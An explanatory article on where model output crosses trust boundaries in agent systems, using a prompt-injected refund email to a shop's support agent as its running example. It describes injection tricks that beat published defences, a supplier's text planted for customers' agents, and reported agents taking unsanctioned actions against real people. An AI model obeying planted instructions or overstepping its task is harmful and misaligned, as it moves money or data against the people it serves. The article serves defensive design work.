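# Where model outputs cross trust boundaries in agentic AI pipelines

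## What a trust boundary is and why model output counts as untrusted

An AI agent connects a large language model to ordinary software, so that the model's text can trigger actions such as running a search or a script, making a payment, or sending an email. When a language model is used on its own, a false or malicious sentence does harm only if somebody believes it. In an agent, another component may carry out the same sentence as a command, often with permissions that whoever caused the model to write it never had.

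*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, sorts an agent's tools by their effect on the outside world. Retrieval tools collect information, for instance by searching or reading a file, while execution tools change something, for instance by writing files, sending emails or running commands. Most of the security problems come from having both kinds in one system, because text that a retrieval tool brings in can influence what an execution tool does.

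### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The developer supplies a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and the user supplies a task. Both go into the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes. The model then writes some text and, if it needs something from outside, a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and its arguments. Separate software, not the model, parses the call, runs the function and appends the result to the context. The model reads the longer context and writes again, and the loop ends when an output contains no tool call.

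He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of how to harden agents against attack, put this in a line of notation. At step $t$ the model reads

$$H_t = (s,\ t_u,\ a_{1:t-1},\ o_{1:t-1}),$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $t_u$ the user's task, $a_{1:t-1}$ everything the model has written so far and $o_{1:t-1}$ everything the tools have returned. The developer's instructions and a stranger's web page therefore sit in one sequence of text. The sequence also keeps growing. If the result at step 3 contains hostile text, the model reads that text again at step 4, at step 5 and at every step after.

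### A support agent and a dishonest email

The example used from here on is an invented shop with a support agent that reads customer emails, looks up orders, issues refunds, runs report scripts, keeps notes and writes replies. An email arrives saying that the parcel for a 40-euro order came damaged. Further down, the email has a paragraph worded like an internal notice, asking for 2,000 euros to go to another account. When the agent fetches the email, that paragraph enters the model's context, and the model's next output may be a refund call for 2,000 euros.

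That paragraph is a prompt injection, which is text planted in what a model reads to make it follow the planter's instructions. Researchers call it indirect when it arrives in material the agent fetches, and direct when somebody types it into the agent's input. The email is a source, an input that an attacker may control. The refund is a sink, an operation with a security-relevant effect. A trust boundary lies somewhere between them, at the point where data passes from a less trusted component to one that will act on it with more authority. A crossing is a place where the model's output passes such a boundary. The support agent has crossings where it makes the refund call, runs a script, saves a note, and sends a reply.

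Taint marks data that came from an untrusted source or was influenced by one. The figure of 2,000 euros, copied from the email, is clearly tainted. Strictly speaking, everything the model writes after reading the email is tainted too, because nobody can tell from an output alone which words in the context shaped it.

An attacker does not always need to give the agent an instruction. Kim and colleagues list malicious data as a separate route, and one of their examples is attacker-supplied values for financial parameters. Suppose the email gives the thief's bank details as the customer's own. The agent would do its job as usual and send the money to the thief. Software that looks for suspicious commands would miss this because the email contains none.

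Indirect injection also differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get forbidden help from the model. Refusing is enough to stop a jailbreak. As He and colleagues point out, an agent facing an indirect injection has to ignore the planted text and still use the legitimate data around it. If a support agent stops work at every odd email, it protects the 2,000 euros, but the customer with a damaged parcel doesn't get a refund.

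### The confused deputy

The pattern is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Because the compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in SYSX, the company had given it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records.

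One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler had the right licence, so the operating system allowed the request, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

No component had broken a rule. The user had no authority over the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's authority. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its invoker and its own licence, with no way to specify which one applied to a given write. A check on file names would not have helped much, because some requests to write in SYSX were legitimate and the list of sensitive files kept changing. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

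Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable grant to perform a specific action on a specific resource. Instead of naming the output file, the user gives the compiler a capability that both identifies the file and authorises writing to it. A user without access to the billing file has no such capability to give, so the trick fails even though nothing checks the file name.

The support agent is a deputy of this kind. The shop authorizes it to pay refunds, and a stranger's email supplies the amount and the account. The payment service receives a well-formed request from a program that is allowed to make such requests.

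### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Readers with a background in web security will recognise the similarity to SQL injection and may think of the same remedy. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, a visitor who types fragments of SQL can read or change the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with empty slots and supplies the visitor's text separately as values, which the database engine never interprets as part of the command.

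In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns against the analogy with SQL injection. He argues that parameterised queries work because a database engine handles commands and values differently. A language model has no such distinction to enforce. It predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from all the tokens so far, whether they come from a developer's instruction or a customer's email. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

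Parameterised queries still help protect a database that receives the model's output, but they cannot protect the model itself from prompt injection. David C grants that developers can make injection harder by marking untrusted text, training the model to rank the developer's instructions above anything in the data, or scanning for attacks. He describes all of these measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent injection completely.

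He therefore proposes to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could fix his compiler, but a designer who uses a language model has to assume that it will sometimes be confused and limit the consequences. On this view, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the shop, the worst case is that anyone who can send an email can use the refund function.

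David C also cites a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is simple, but it can keep an agent from doing its job. A customer may ask for a refund but may not issue one, so an agent that has just read a customer's email could not issue one either, even if the shop wanted the agent largely for that purpose. Much of the design work in later sections is about finding narrower limits that still protect the system.

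### Three ways a good model produces a bad call

Somebody may have planted instructions in the text a model reads, though the best current models resist most attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%, on tests that OpenAI generates with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The lower figure matches the 3.77% failure rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, so attacks in text from tools succeeded far more often than attacks in text from the user. TechRepublic adds that these percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments. They are not the chance of a breach in a real deployment.

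A remaining failure rate of 0.21% is small for one email, but an attacker can send many. If attempts were independent, a hundred would produce at least one success about 19% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the setting matters a great deal. VentureBeat reported figures from February 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that show both effects. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Where the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts at 17.8% had been independent, that chance would have passed 99% within 25 attempts. The slower climb suggests that some scenarios resist repeated attacks while others fail early. Interpreting a single headline percentage for a particular agent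 therefore requires knowing the setting and the number of attempts.

The party planting instructions for an agent may be a known supplier rather than a criminal or a stranger. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) described a case in which a large supplier addressed instructions to its customers' agents. A developer was querying his Alibaba Cloud account through the company's official command-line tool when some calls began to return errors. Instead of the normal answer, he received 7,153 bytes of English text written for the AI agent running the queries. It contained requests for the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the public IP address, and the agent's name, model, current task, instructions and available tools.

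The developer supplied nothing. He repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, which cryptographically proves its identity, and found a valid one for Alibaba Cloud's domain. The server returned the text only when a request included the official tool's exact identifying string. He ran these checks on his own machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company then confirmed the practice. It called the responses a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would no longer return such information as prompts. There is no evidence that any agent complied.

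The certificate proved where the text came from, but that was no reason to obey it. A designer who marks only emails and web pages as untrusted sources, and trusts whatever a paid supplier's interface returns, would have let this text through unmarked.

*The model erred.* The support agent can issue a wrong refund without any attacker. It may misread an order number, or refund a whole order when the customer returned one item. In their November 2026 experiments, He and colleagues measured how often agents finished their tasks when nobody was attacking them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), an account of the study for Help Net Security, reports that Qwen3-4B, a small model, completed 61.86% of these tasks, and 64.95% after training against injections. More than a third of the tasks went unfinished in both cases, though larger models do better and an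 unfinished task may be a harmless stop rather than a wrong action.

*The model did something nobody asked for.* The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, under deliberately permissive conditions, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the shop, the equivalent might be an agent told to clear the complaints queue that gives everyone a full refund because refunds close tickets.

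These causes need different fixes in the model, but the payment service cannot tell them apart. It receives a function name, an amount and an account number, and those fields don't show whether the request came from a thief, a misreading or a plan that went beyond what the user asked. Model output therefore counts as untrusted even when the model is good and the prompt is careful, because the receiving component can check the request but not the model's reasons for making it.

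### What training and filters can do

Many researchers have tried to fix the model or put a filter beside it, which would be simpler. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, repeatedly trying a text, scoring the result and revising the text until something worked. Some of the attacks were automated, and others came from a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

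Defences that rely on wording did badly against adaptive attacks. Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious action as a credential check that had to come before the user's task. Repeating the task doesn't stop this attack, because the model still appears to be working towards that task.

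Training on collected attacks did no better. Attacks from a standard set succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but attacks found by adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

Filters are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Nasr and colleagues tested four of them against adaptive attacks. Three let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. One successful attack was a bland note stating that, under company policy, rescheduling a calendar entry required deleting a certain file. A filter strict enough to block such notes would also block many legitimate ones. Filters were still somewhat useful against unsophisticated attackers.

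MELON, which runs the agent twice, was probably the cleverest of the broken defences. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the tool results must have caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. Adaptive search beat MELON 76% of the time without using any information about how it worked. An attacker who knew the design raised the success rate to 95% just by adding a condition that told the model to ignore the planted instructions if it was summarising.

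These percentages are higher than the shop should ordinarily expect. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, in the filter tests, the filter's own confidence score, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, not what resources that would take. Somebody emailing a shop sees only the replies. But the human participants, some of whom had limited information and feedback, succeeded in every scenario, so limiting what attackers can see gives little protection.

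Results since then are better, largely because of training in which an automated attacker keeps producing new attacks. OpenAI's GPT-Red works this way. He et al. showed that the number of attacks collected is a poor guide to how well training on them protects a model. They ran two automated attackers against Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The model trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack. Under the worst of three attacks not seen in training, it was hijacked on 19 of 40 difficult test tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on RL-Hammer's collection. The sample is small, though the pattern held in three of the four set-ups. The likely reason is repetition, since an attacker that finds a working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's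 task is already complete, earns its reward by rewording that trick thousands of times.

PIPETTE, their own method, rewards the automated attacker for finding new kinds of trick and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, fixed attacks almost never worked. Attacks that were automatically rewritten over around 250 tries still hijacked between 0% and 10% of the 40 difficult tasks, depending on the model. This is a large improvement on the 2025 results, but these attackers were programs, and the strongest attackers in the earlier study were people.

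A better model is worth paying for because it makes fewer bad refund calls, but it doesn't give the shop a number it can rely on against an attacker who has time and a new idea. David C advises putting the effort into safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. A refund function that pays no more than the price of the order, and only to the account that paid for it, would reject the 2,000-euro call without needing to identify who or what was behind it.

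## Finding the crossings in a system's code

A limit on refunds protects only the refund crossing. To protect the rest of the system, the developer needs a list of all the crossings. One person can make this list for a small agent by reading the code. For larger agents, researchers have built programs that do much of the searching.

### Listing the crossings by hand

The method adapts taint analysis, which security engineers have long used on ordinary software. The analyst follows data from each source through the program to see whether it reaches a sink. In an agent, the analyst can't trace data through the model, because no line of code shows how an email led to a refund call. The analyst therefore treats every model response as a new source, regardless of the model's input, and traces each path from there to a sink.

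Many sinks are easy to search for by name. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents with many tools, lists Python functions that run shell commands, evaluate text as code, send network requests, fill in page templates or execute database queries. Finding one of these functions is not enough, because an attacker cannot influence a command that is always the same. Wu and colleagues therefore trace the function's argument back through each assignment and keep the function on the list only if the argument comes from the tool's input.

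A search of this kind would find the support agent's script runner and its database call, but it could easily miss the refund, which in code probably looks like a harmless request to the payment company's fixed address with an amount inside it. Some scanners leave such functions out on purpose. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) excludes any tool designed to perform a privileged operation, because using it that way is expected behaviour. That makes sense when hunting for bugs, but the shop needs the refund on its list because the function's purpose is to move money. Its developer has to go through the tools one at a time and work out what each can change or disclose.

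Two more crossings have no tool attached to them. The software that picks tool calls out of the model's text has to parse that text first, and parsers have bugs. Staff may also read the agent's conversations in a browser, which will display whatever the model wrote. With these added, the support agent's list looks like this:

| What the model writes | What receives it | What can go wrong without a check |
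|---|---|---|
| An order number, or a whole query | Order database | The agent returns another customer's address, or the query alters records |
| Order number, amount and account | Payment service | 2,000 euros go to a thief |
| A report script, or arguments for one | Script interpreter or shell | Commands run with the agent's access to files and the network |
| A note | Notes store, and later the model itself | Text planted in one email influences a refund weeks later |
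| Recipient and text of a reply | Mail server, then the recipient's mail program | Private data leaves the shop, or a customer follows a malicious link |
| Any text that ends up in the log | Staff member's browser | Code hidden in the text runs in the staff member's session |
| Text in the format of a tool call | Parser that extracts the calls | A malformed call exploits the parser before any tool can check it |

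The note differs from the other rows because saving it harms nobody. It later passes through the model into another call, so the analyst has to trace it a second time.

### What public vulnerability records show

Public records give some idea of which crossings have failed in real software. For *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) searched three public databases for vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components listed by Huntr, a platform that pays people to report security flaws in AI software. After removing duplicates, they had 2,888 vulnerabilities. Five security researchers independently labelled every record and settled disagreements by discussion.

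Of the 2,888, only 116 involved language models. In 75 of those, an attacker could exploit the flaw without any model producing output. One flaw in the Transformers library, for example, let a malicious model file run code as soon as somebody loaded it. Exploiting the other 41 required a model as a step in the attack. Ma and colleagues call these LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and their dataset LiLCVE, after CVE, the standard numbering scheme for publicly known flaws.

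They sort the 41 flaws by what the surrounding software did with the model's output. In 20, it executed code or an expression the model had written. In seven, it ran a database query from the model, and in another seven, the model chose a privileged tool or filled in its arguments. Four flaws were in interfaces that displayed model output unsafely. The last three were in software that parses model output or passes it to other functions, including the tool-call parser of vLLM, a program for running models.

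Of the 41 flaws, 51.2% were rated critical. The paper gives two different sets of figures for how far this exceeds the share among other flaws. The abstract says the critical share is 15.5% higher than among flaws in AI software that don't involve a model's output, and 30.3% higher than among conventional flaws. The body of the paper gives 28.8% and 35.1%. Both sets show a higher critical share, but neither is safe to quote as the size of the gap. Some of the gap may also come from the mix of cases, since about half of the 41 flaws allow code execution, which usually gets a high severity rating in any kind of software.

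These counts don't measure how likely a given crossing is to fail, because nobody knows how many systems had the same crossing and handled it properly. The sample also leaves out private software, and a shop that found a flaw in its own refund agent would normally fix it without publishing a record. Open-source frameworks mostly supply general parts, such as code runners and query builders, and each business adds its own actions, so the count of seven tool-action flaws probably understates that problem. Bounties also steer people towards the targets that pay. Ma and colleagues excluded cases without enough evidence that a model was needed, so 41 is a cautious count.

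The mix of flaws depends on the sample. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 flaws from 45 servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents discover and call tools. Twenty-seven were command injections, in which an attacker's text becomes part of an operating-system command. Nine were path traversals, in which a file name leads outside the permitted folder. Only two were code injections, presumably because these servers mostly receive arguments rather than whole programs. Three quarters of the flaws took effect when an agent called a tool, which supports starting the search at the model's output.

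### Where repairs go wrong

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI tools could repair the flaws in LiLCVE. They combined five repair agents with four models and accepted a patch only if it blocked every test attack and kept the software's normal functions working. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws, 10.8 percentage points less than their average for the 75 flaws that did not need a model. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41. Newer models would probably do better, but people can also learn from the tools' mistakes.

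One flaw was that LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, directly executed SQL written by the model. An attacker could create files on the machine by getting the model to write an `ATTACH DATABASE` command. A repair agent tried to block dangerous keywords, but its patch also rejected harmless queries containing names such as "attach". The developers' patch used a database engine feature that blocks the action itself, however the query is worded, and still allows ordinary reads.

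Another flaw let HTML from the model run in the browsers of people using the chat program ChuanhuChatGPT. The repair agent neutralised HTML in the loop that processes normal messages, but some messages arrived already wrapped in formatting, and the program returned these before they reached the new check. The developers put the check at the last step before display, which every message has to pass.

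Both failed patches tried to recognise bad output before it reached the sink, while the working patches acted at the sink itself, where all the paths meet. This is a practical reason to organise the list of crossings by receiving component, as the support agent's table does. If a developer overlooks a path to the payment service, a limit inside the refund function will still apply to that path.

Human repairs fall short as well. Of the 41 repaired MCP flaws that Shi and colleagues examined, four remained exploitable.

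### An old weakness reached by a new route

Most of the flaws in these samples have names that predate language models. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) build a classification on this observation, using LLM2X for an attack that reaches a classic web weakness X through a model. They drew five of their eight variants from documented cases and constructed the other three by analogy.

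| Variant | What the receiving component does wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LLM2SQLi | Runs a database query that the model wrote or altered | Documented |
| LLM2XSS | Displays model output as live web-page code | Documented |
| LLM2SSTI | Evaluates model output as a page template on the server | Documented |
| LLM2CommandInjection | Puts a tool argument into an operating-system command | Documented |
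| LLM2IDOR | Returns a record without checking that the requester may see it | Documented |
| LLM2CSRF | Accepts a forged browser request that writes to the agent's memory | Constructed |
| LLM2XXE | Reads XML from the model and follows its references to outside files | Constructed |
| LLM2SSRF | Sends a network request to any address the model supplies | Constructed, then tested on seven models |

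Their central claim is that the model usually doesn't create the weakness. One documented case closely resembles the support agent. A shop's public chatbot took an order number from a customer's message and passed it to a lookup function, which never checked whose order it was. The order numbers were easy to guess because they had a fixed prefix and six digits. By asking about other people's orders, an outsider obtained email addresses and full shipping details. Anyone able to call the lookup function directly could have done the same. The remedy is to check that the order belongs to the person asking, as web developers already do.

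The claim is right about that lookup function, but it can understate the model's contribution. In another case, a tool server for managing Amazon's cloud services had an ordinary command-injection bug. Such servers often run on a developer's own machine, where outsiders can't connect to them. But an outsider can reach the bug through the model by putting a file in a code repository. If the developer's coding assistant reads the file, text in it can cause the model to add an extra command to its next tool call.

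How often the claim holds also depends on what one counts. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian started from classic web weaknesses and excluded code injection, although running generated code is the largest category in LiLCVE. Ma and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, writing that such flaws "are not merely conventional injection bugs". Yet 65.9% of their 41 cases fall under standard codes for injection and execution weaknesses. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since both papers locate the flaw in the component that receives the output, while Ma and colleagues stress the variety of routes by which output gets there. The 2,000-euro refund fits the old categories least well, because a payment function that pays the stated amount to the stated account has no bug in the usual sense. It lacks a limit, which was unnecessary when only trusted staff could call it.

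LLM2CSRF describes an attack that a developer can miss by starting from model output. A user who is signed in to an AI assistant visits a malicious web page, which makes the user's browser send a request that stores a false entry in the assistant's memory. The model doesn't write the entry and only reads it later. For the support agent's notes, the developer therefore has to list everything that can write to the store, as well as what the model puts there.

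The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, calls the failure that these cases share *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. It defines this as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it goes to other components. OWASP reasons that people can control the output through the prompt, so passing it on unchecked resembles giving them indirect access to the components that receive it. The category describes the missing check in general, while an LLM2X name identifies the particular weakness that the missing check exposes.

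OWASP separates improper output handling from overreliance, which means depending too much on the output being accurate or appropriate. A browser running a script hidden in a reply is clearly improper output handling. The refund example is harder to classify. When the support agent misreads an order number and refunds the wrong customer, the output is only inaccurate, but software acts on it before any person can rely on it. The refund belongs on the list of crossings under either category.

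### How automated finders work

Automated finders combine two older techniques. Static analysis reads code without running it, and fuzzing runs a program many times on varied inputs to see what breaks. Tong Liu and colleagues applied both in LLMSmith in 2024. It traced paths from a user's input through the model to functions that execute code, then tried to exploit those paths with prompts. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, LLMSmith found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and 11 of the vulnerabilities received CVE numbers.

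AgentFuzz (Fengyu Liu and colleagues, 2025) extracts the chains of function calls that lead to a sink and uses a model to write and revise prompts that might trigger those chains. TaintP2X (Junjie He and colleagues, 2026) is a similar tool that looks for "prompt-to-anything" injection.

VIPER-MCP's static phase treats each tool's parameters as sources, because the model fills them in, and reports every path to a sink that has no adequate check along the way. It covers 274 sinks in Python and 93 in JavaScript and TypeScript. A second pass identifies which tool contains each path, because the tester can't tell from a file name alone which tool the agent has to call.

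In the second phase, VIPER-MCP tries to make a real agent follow the path. A model writes prompts in four styles, an agent connected to the server receives them, and monitoring code at the sink records what arrives. If the agent picks the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP rewrites the request. If the agent picks the right tool but the attack text does not get through, VIPER-MCP changes only the attack text. Sun and colleagues ran this on 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which have received CVE numbers so far.

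This approach looks for a flaw inside one tool, but some attacks need several tools. An agent asked to fix a bug might search the web for a patch, download it, save it as a file and run the file. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the agent ends up running a stranger's code. ChainFuzzer finds these chains of tools by working backwards from a dangerous tool, such as the one that runs the file. It links two tools if one returns something that the other accepts, such as a web address, or if one stores data that the other later reads. This produces many chains that no realistic task would need, so a model then discards them.

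Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools between them and reported 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the agents. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 needed more than one tool. In the shop, the corresponding chain would run from an email to a saved note to a report script. Testing only the script runner would not show where its input came from.

The totals from ChainFuzzer and VIPER-MCP are not comparable. Sun and colleagues excluded tools meant to run commands, whereas the main example in the ChainFuzzer paper ends in such a tool. Of ChainFuzzer's 365 findings, 225 start with a malicious user instructing the agent directly. These attacks matter for an agent that a company hosts and opens to the public, but much less for one that runs on its user's own computer. The other 140 findings start with outside content such as web pages. The dishonest email to the support agent is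 also outside content.

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the agent's existing defences to the search. Its program, AgentLens, draws a graph of an agent's components and marks each with known or suspected weaknesses and any guardrails, such as permission checks. It then looks for routes from an entry point to a critical operation. For each route, it writes a conversation of up to five turns that leads the agent to the operation through a plausible task, because some operations become available only partway through a task. It found 70 routes and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in five widely used coding agents, and 12 of the vulnerabilities have CVE numbers.

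Lv and colleagues count more kinds of harm than the earlier tools do. In one of their CVEs, the coding agent Aider wrote insecure database code after reading a coding standard that an attacker had supplied. No dangerous function ran during the attack, so a search for paths to known sinks would have missed it.

### False alarms and missed flaws

Static analysis alone raises many false alarms, because the agent may never take a given path in the code. Agent Audit, a static tool that Lv and colleagues used for comparison, reported dummy passwords in test files as leaked credentials. It found no real vulnerabilities in Langflow, a program for building agents, where AgentLens found 11. Scanners that rely on tool descriptions also do poorly. Sun and colleagues ran one from Cisco that relies largely on them, and it wrongly flagged 32 of 130 safe servers. It also missed 95 of 130 vulnerable ones,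 since a description rarely shows how the code builds a command.

Running the attack removes most false alarms. VIPER-MCP raised none on the same 130 safe servers and missed 10 of the 130 vulnerable ones, or 7.7%. That miss rate is low partly because 67 of the vulnerable servers were in the test set as VIPER-MCP's own earlier discoveries. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to types of flaw that the program does not look for, such as SQL injection, so all ten were presumably among the 63 servers taken from public records, which would make the miss rate on those about 16%. AgentLens found 15 of 20 publicly known flaws in the agent OpenClaw.

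A finder that reports only what it can trigger will miss any flaw that the model's behavior keeps it from triggering. One obstacle is that models don't reliably repeat the same steps. Wu and colleagues wrote prompts that spelled out a chain of tools in order, and the agent followed the whole chain in only 27% of runs. After the prompts were revised automatically, it did so in 95%. Lv and colleagues report that AgentFuzz identified 171 call chains in Aider, but none of its 30 starting prompts reached a sink.

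Models also change the values that they pass on. One server that VIPER-MCP tested put a file path directly into a shell command between double quotes, so a path containing a quotation mark and a semicolon could end the command and start another. The model repeatedly escaped the quotation mark or removed the semicolon. The attack text got through intact only in the seventh round, after the prompt described it as a string that must not be altered. A tester who stopped at the sixth round would have recorded no exploit, even though the code was vulnerable.

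The testing model can fail as well. When Sun and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the attack prompts, it mostly refused, and VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in at most two of the 130 vulnerable servers. With GPT-5.4-mini, it triggered flaws in between 83 and 88. A report with no findings may therefore be due to the choice of testing model rather than the safety of the software. Likewise, the 26 of AgentLens's 70 routes that are unconfirmed may still be unsafe.

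Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by testing without the model. When Ma and colleagues checked repairs, they fed the receiving code preset malicious outputs instead of a live model's responses. The shop can do the same for each row of its table, for instance by passing the refund function a well-formed call to refund 2,000 euros on a 40-euro order. The test doesn't measure how easily an attacker could make the model produce that call, but it gives the same result every time and stays valid when the shop changes models.

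## Tool calls: which action and which arguments

Suppose a member of the shop's staff asks the support agent to deal with the complaint about order A1042, the 40-euro order with the damaged parcel. The agent reads the dishonest email, looks up the order and writes this call:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "A1042",
    "amount": 2000,
    "account": "ACC-7731"
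  }
}
```

The call is only text, so no money has moved yet. The agent's software parses it and sends the name and arguments to the server that offers the refund tool. The server runs the refund function, which contacts the payment company with the shop's credentials, and the payment company transfers the money.

Software can stop the call at any of these steps, but each step has different information available. The agent's software has the staff member's request, and the refund function can look up the order. The payment company receives only a valid instruction from the shop, so any check on whether the refund makes sense has to come earlier.

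### Four checks on one refund

The simplest check is whether the call is well formed. Under *Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification, every tool has a schema that lists its arguments and their types, and servers must validate all inputs. The refund tool's schema might require text for the order number, a number for the amount and text for the account, and the 2,000-euro call would pass. A schema can also set a maximum. A limit of 500 euros would stop this call but still allow a 300-euro refund on a 40-euro order, because the developer fixes the schema in advance and it doesn't contain order prices.

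A privilege check tests whether the task requires this tool. An agent answering a question about delivery times doesn't need to issue refunds, so the shop could withhold the refund tool from it. MCP supports a coarse version of this by letting a server list different tools for callers with different permissions. But a damaged parcel is an ordinary reason for a refund, so the 2,000-euro call passes this check too.

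The tool call fails the argument check, which tests whether the values suit the task. Order A1042 cost 40 euros, and the customer paid from a different account.

The call also fails the effect check, which compares what the call would change with what somebody authorised. The staff member who asked the agent to handle the complaint authorised at most a 40-euro refund to the customer, but the call would send 2,000 euros to a stranger.

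For this refund, the argument and effect checks give the same answer because the arguments describe the payment almost completely. For other calls, the answers can differ. Suppose the refund tool has no account argument and pays the account on the customer's profile, which a thief changed last week. A call to refund 40 euros on order A1042 would then have correct arguments but send the money to the thief.

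The wording of the error message after a failed check also matters. The MCP specification recommends passing errors such as an out-of-range value back to the model so that it can correct the call and retry. This helps when the model has misread an order number. But if the model is following planted instructions, it can use an error message that gives the limit as 40 euros to get the next call accepted. It then requests 40 euros for the thief's account, and the shop loses the money unless it has also restricted which accounts can receive it.

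### Giving the model less to choose

Microsoft advises developers using its Agent Framework to treat arguments from a model like user input to a web API. It recommends checking values against an allowlist where possible, and otherwise limiting their type, range and length. The framework runs tools without approval unless the developer adds an approval step, so these checks may be the only thing preventing a bad call from running.

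The checks have to be in code, as an experiment by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian illustrates. They built TicketOracle, a concert website with an AI assistant, to test server-side request forgery, an attack in which an outsider gets a server to send a request the outsider could not send directly. The assistant has one tool, which fetches any web address it receives. An administrative interface on the same machine accepts requests only from that machine, so the assistant's tool can reach it even though outsiders cannot.

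In April 2026, they tried five attacks on seven models, running each combination ten times. In four of the attacks, the attacker typed a request into the chat. One probed a network port, one read out user records, one deleted users or events, and the "blind" one made a change that returned no visible response. In the fifth, the attacker planted an instruction in a concert review, which the assistant read when an innocent user asked about the event. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

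| Model | Port probe | Data leak | Deletion | Blind change | Planted review | Planted review, with allow-list in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
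| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the last column, the researchers added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt and told the model to refuse all others. The four direct attacks then failed on every model. The researchers next used the planted review to announce that the list now included the administrative address, and Llama 3.3 fetched that address in all ten trials.

Llama's rise from six successes to ten may not be due to the list, because the researchers also changed the wording of the review. The ten trials in each set also shared one conversation, so they were not independent. But the experiment does show the weakness of putting the list in the prompt, where other text can contradict it. If code had compared the address with the list, no review could have added an address to the list.

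GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt. Newer models would probably resist these attacks too, since the researchers did not refine their prompts against particular models. But the tool would still fetch any address that a better attack got a model to supply. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply only an event identifier, which the application validates and then uses to build the address.

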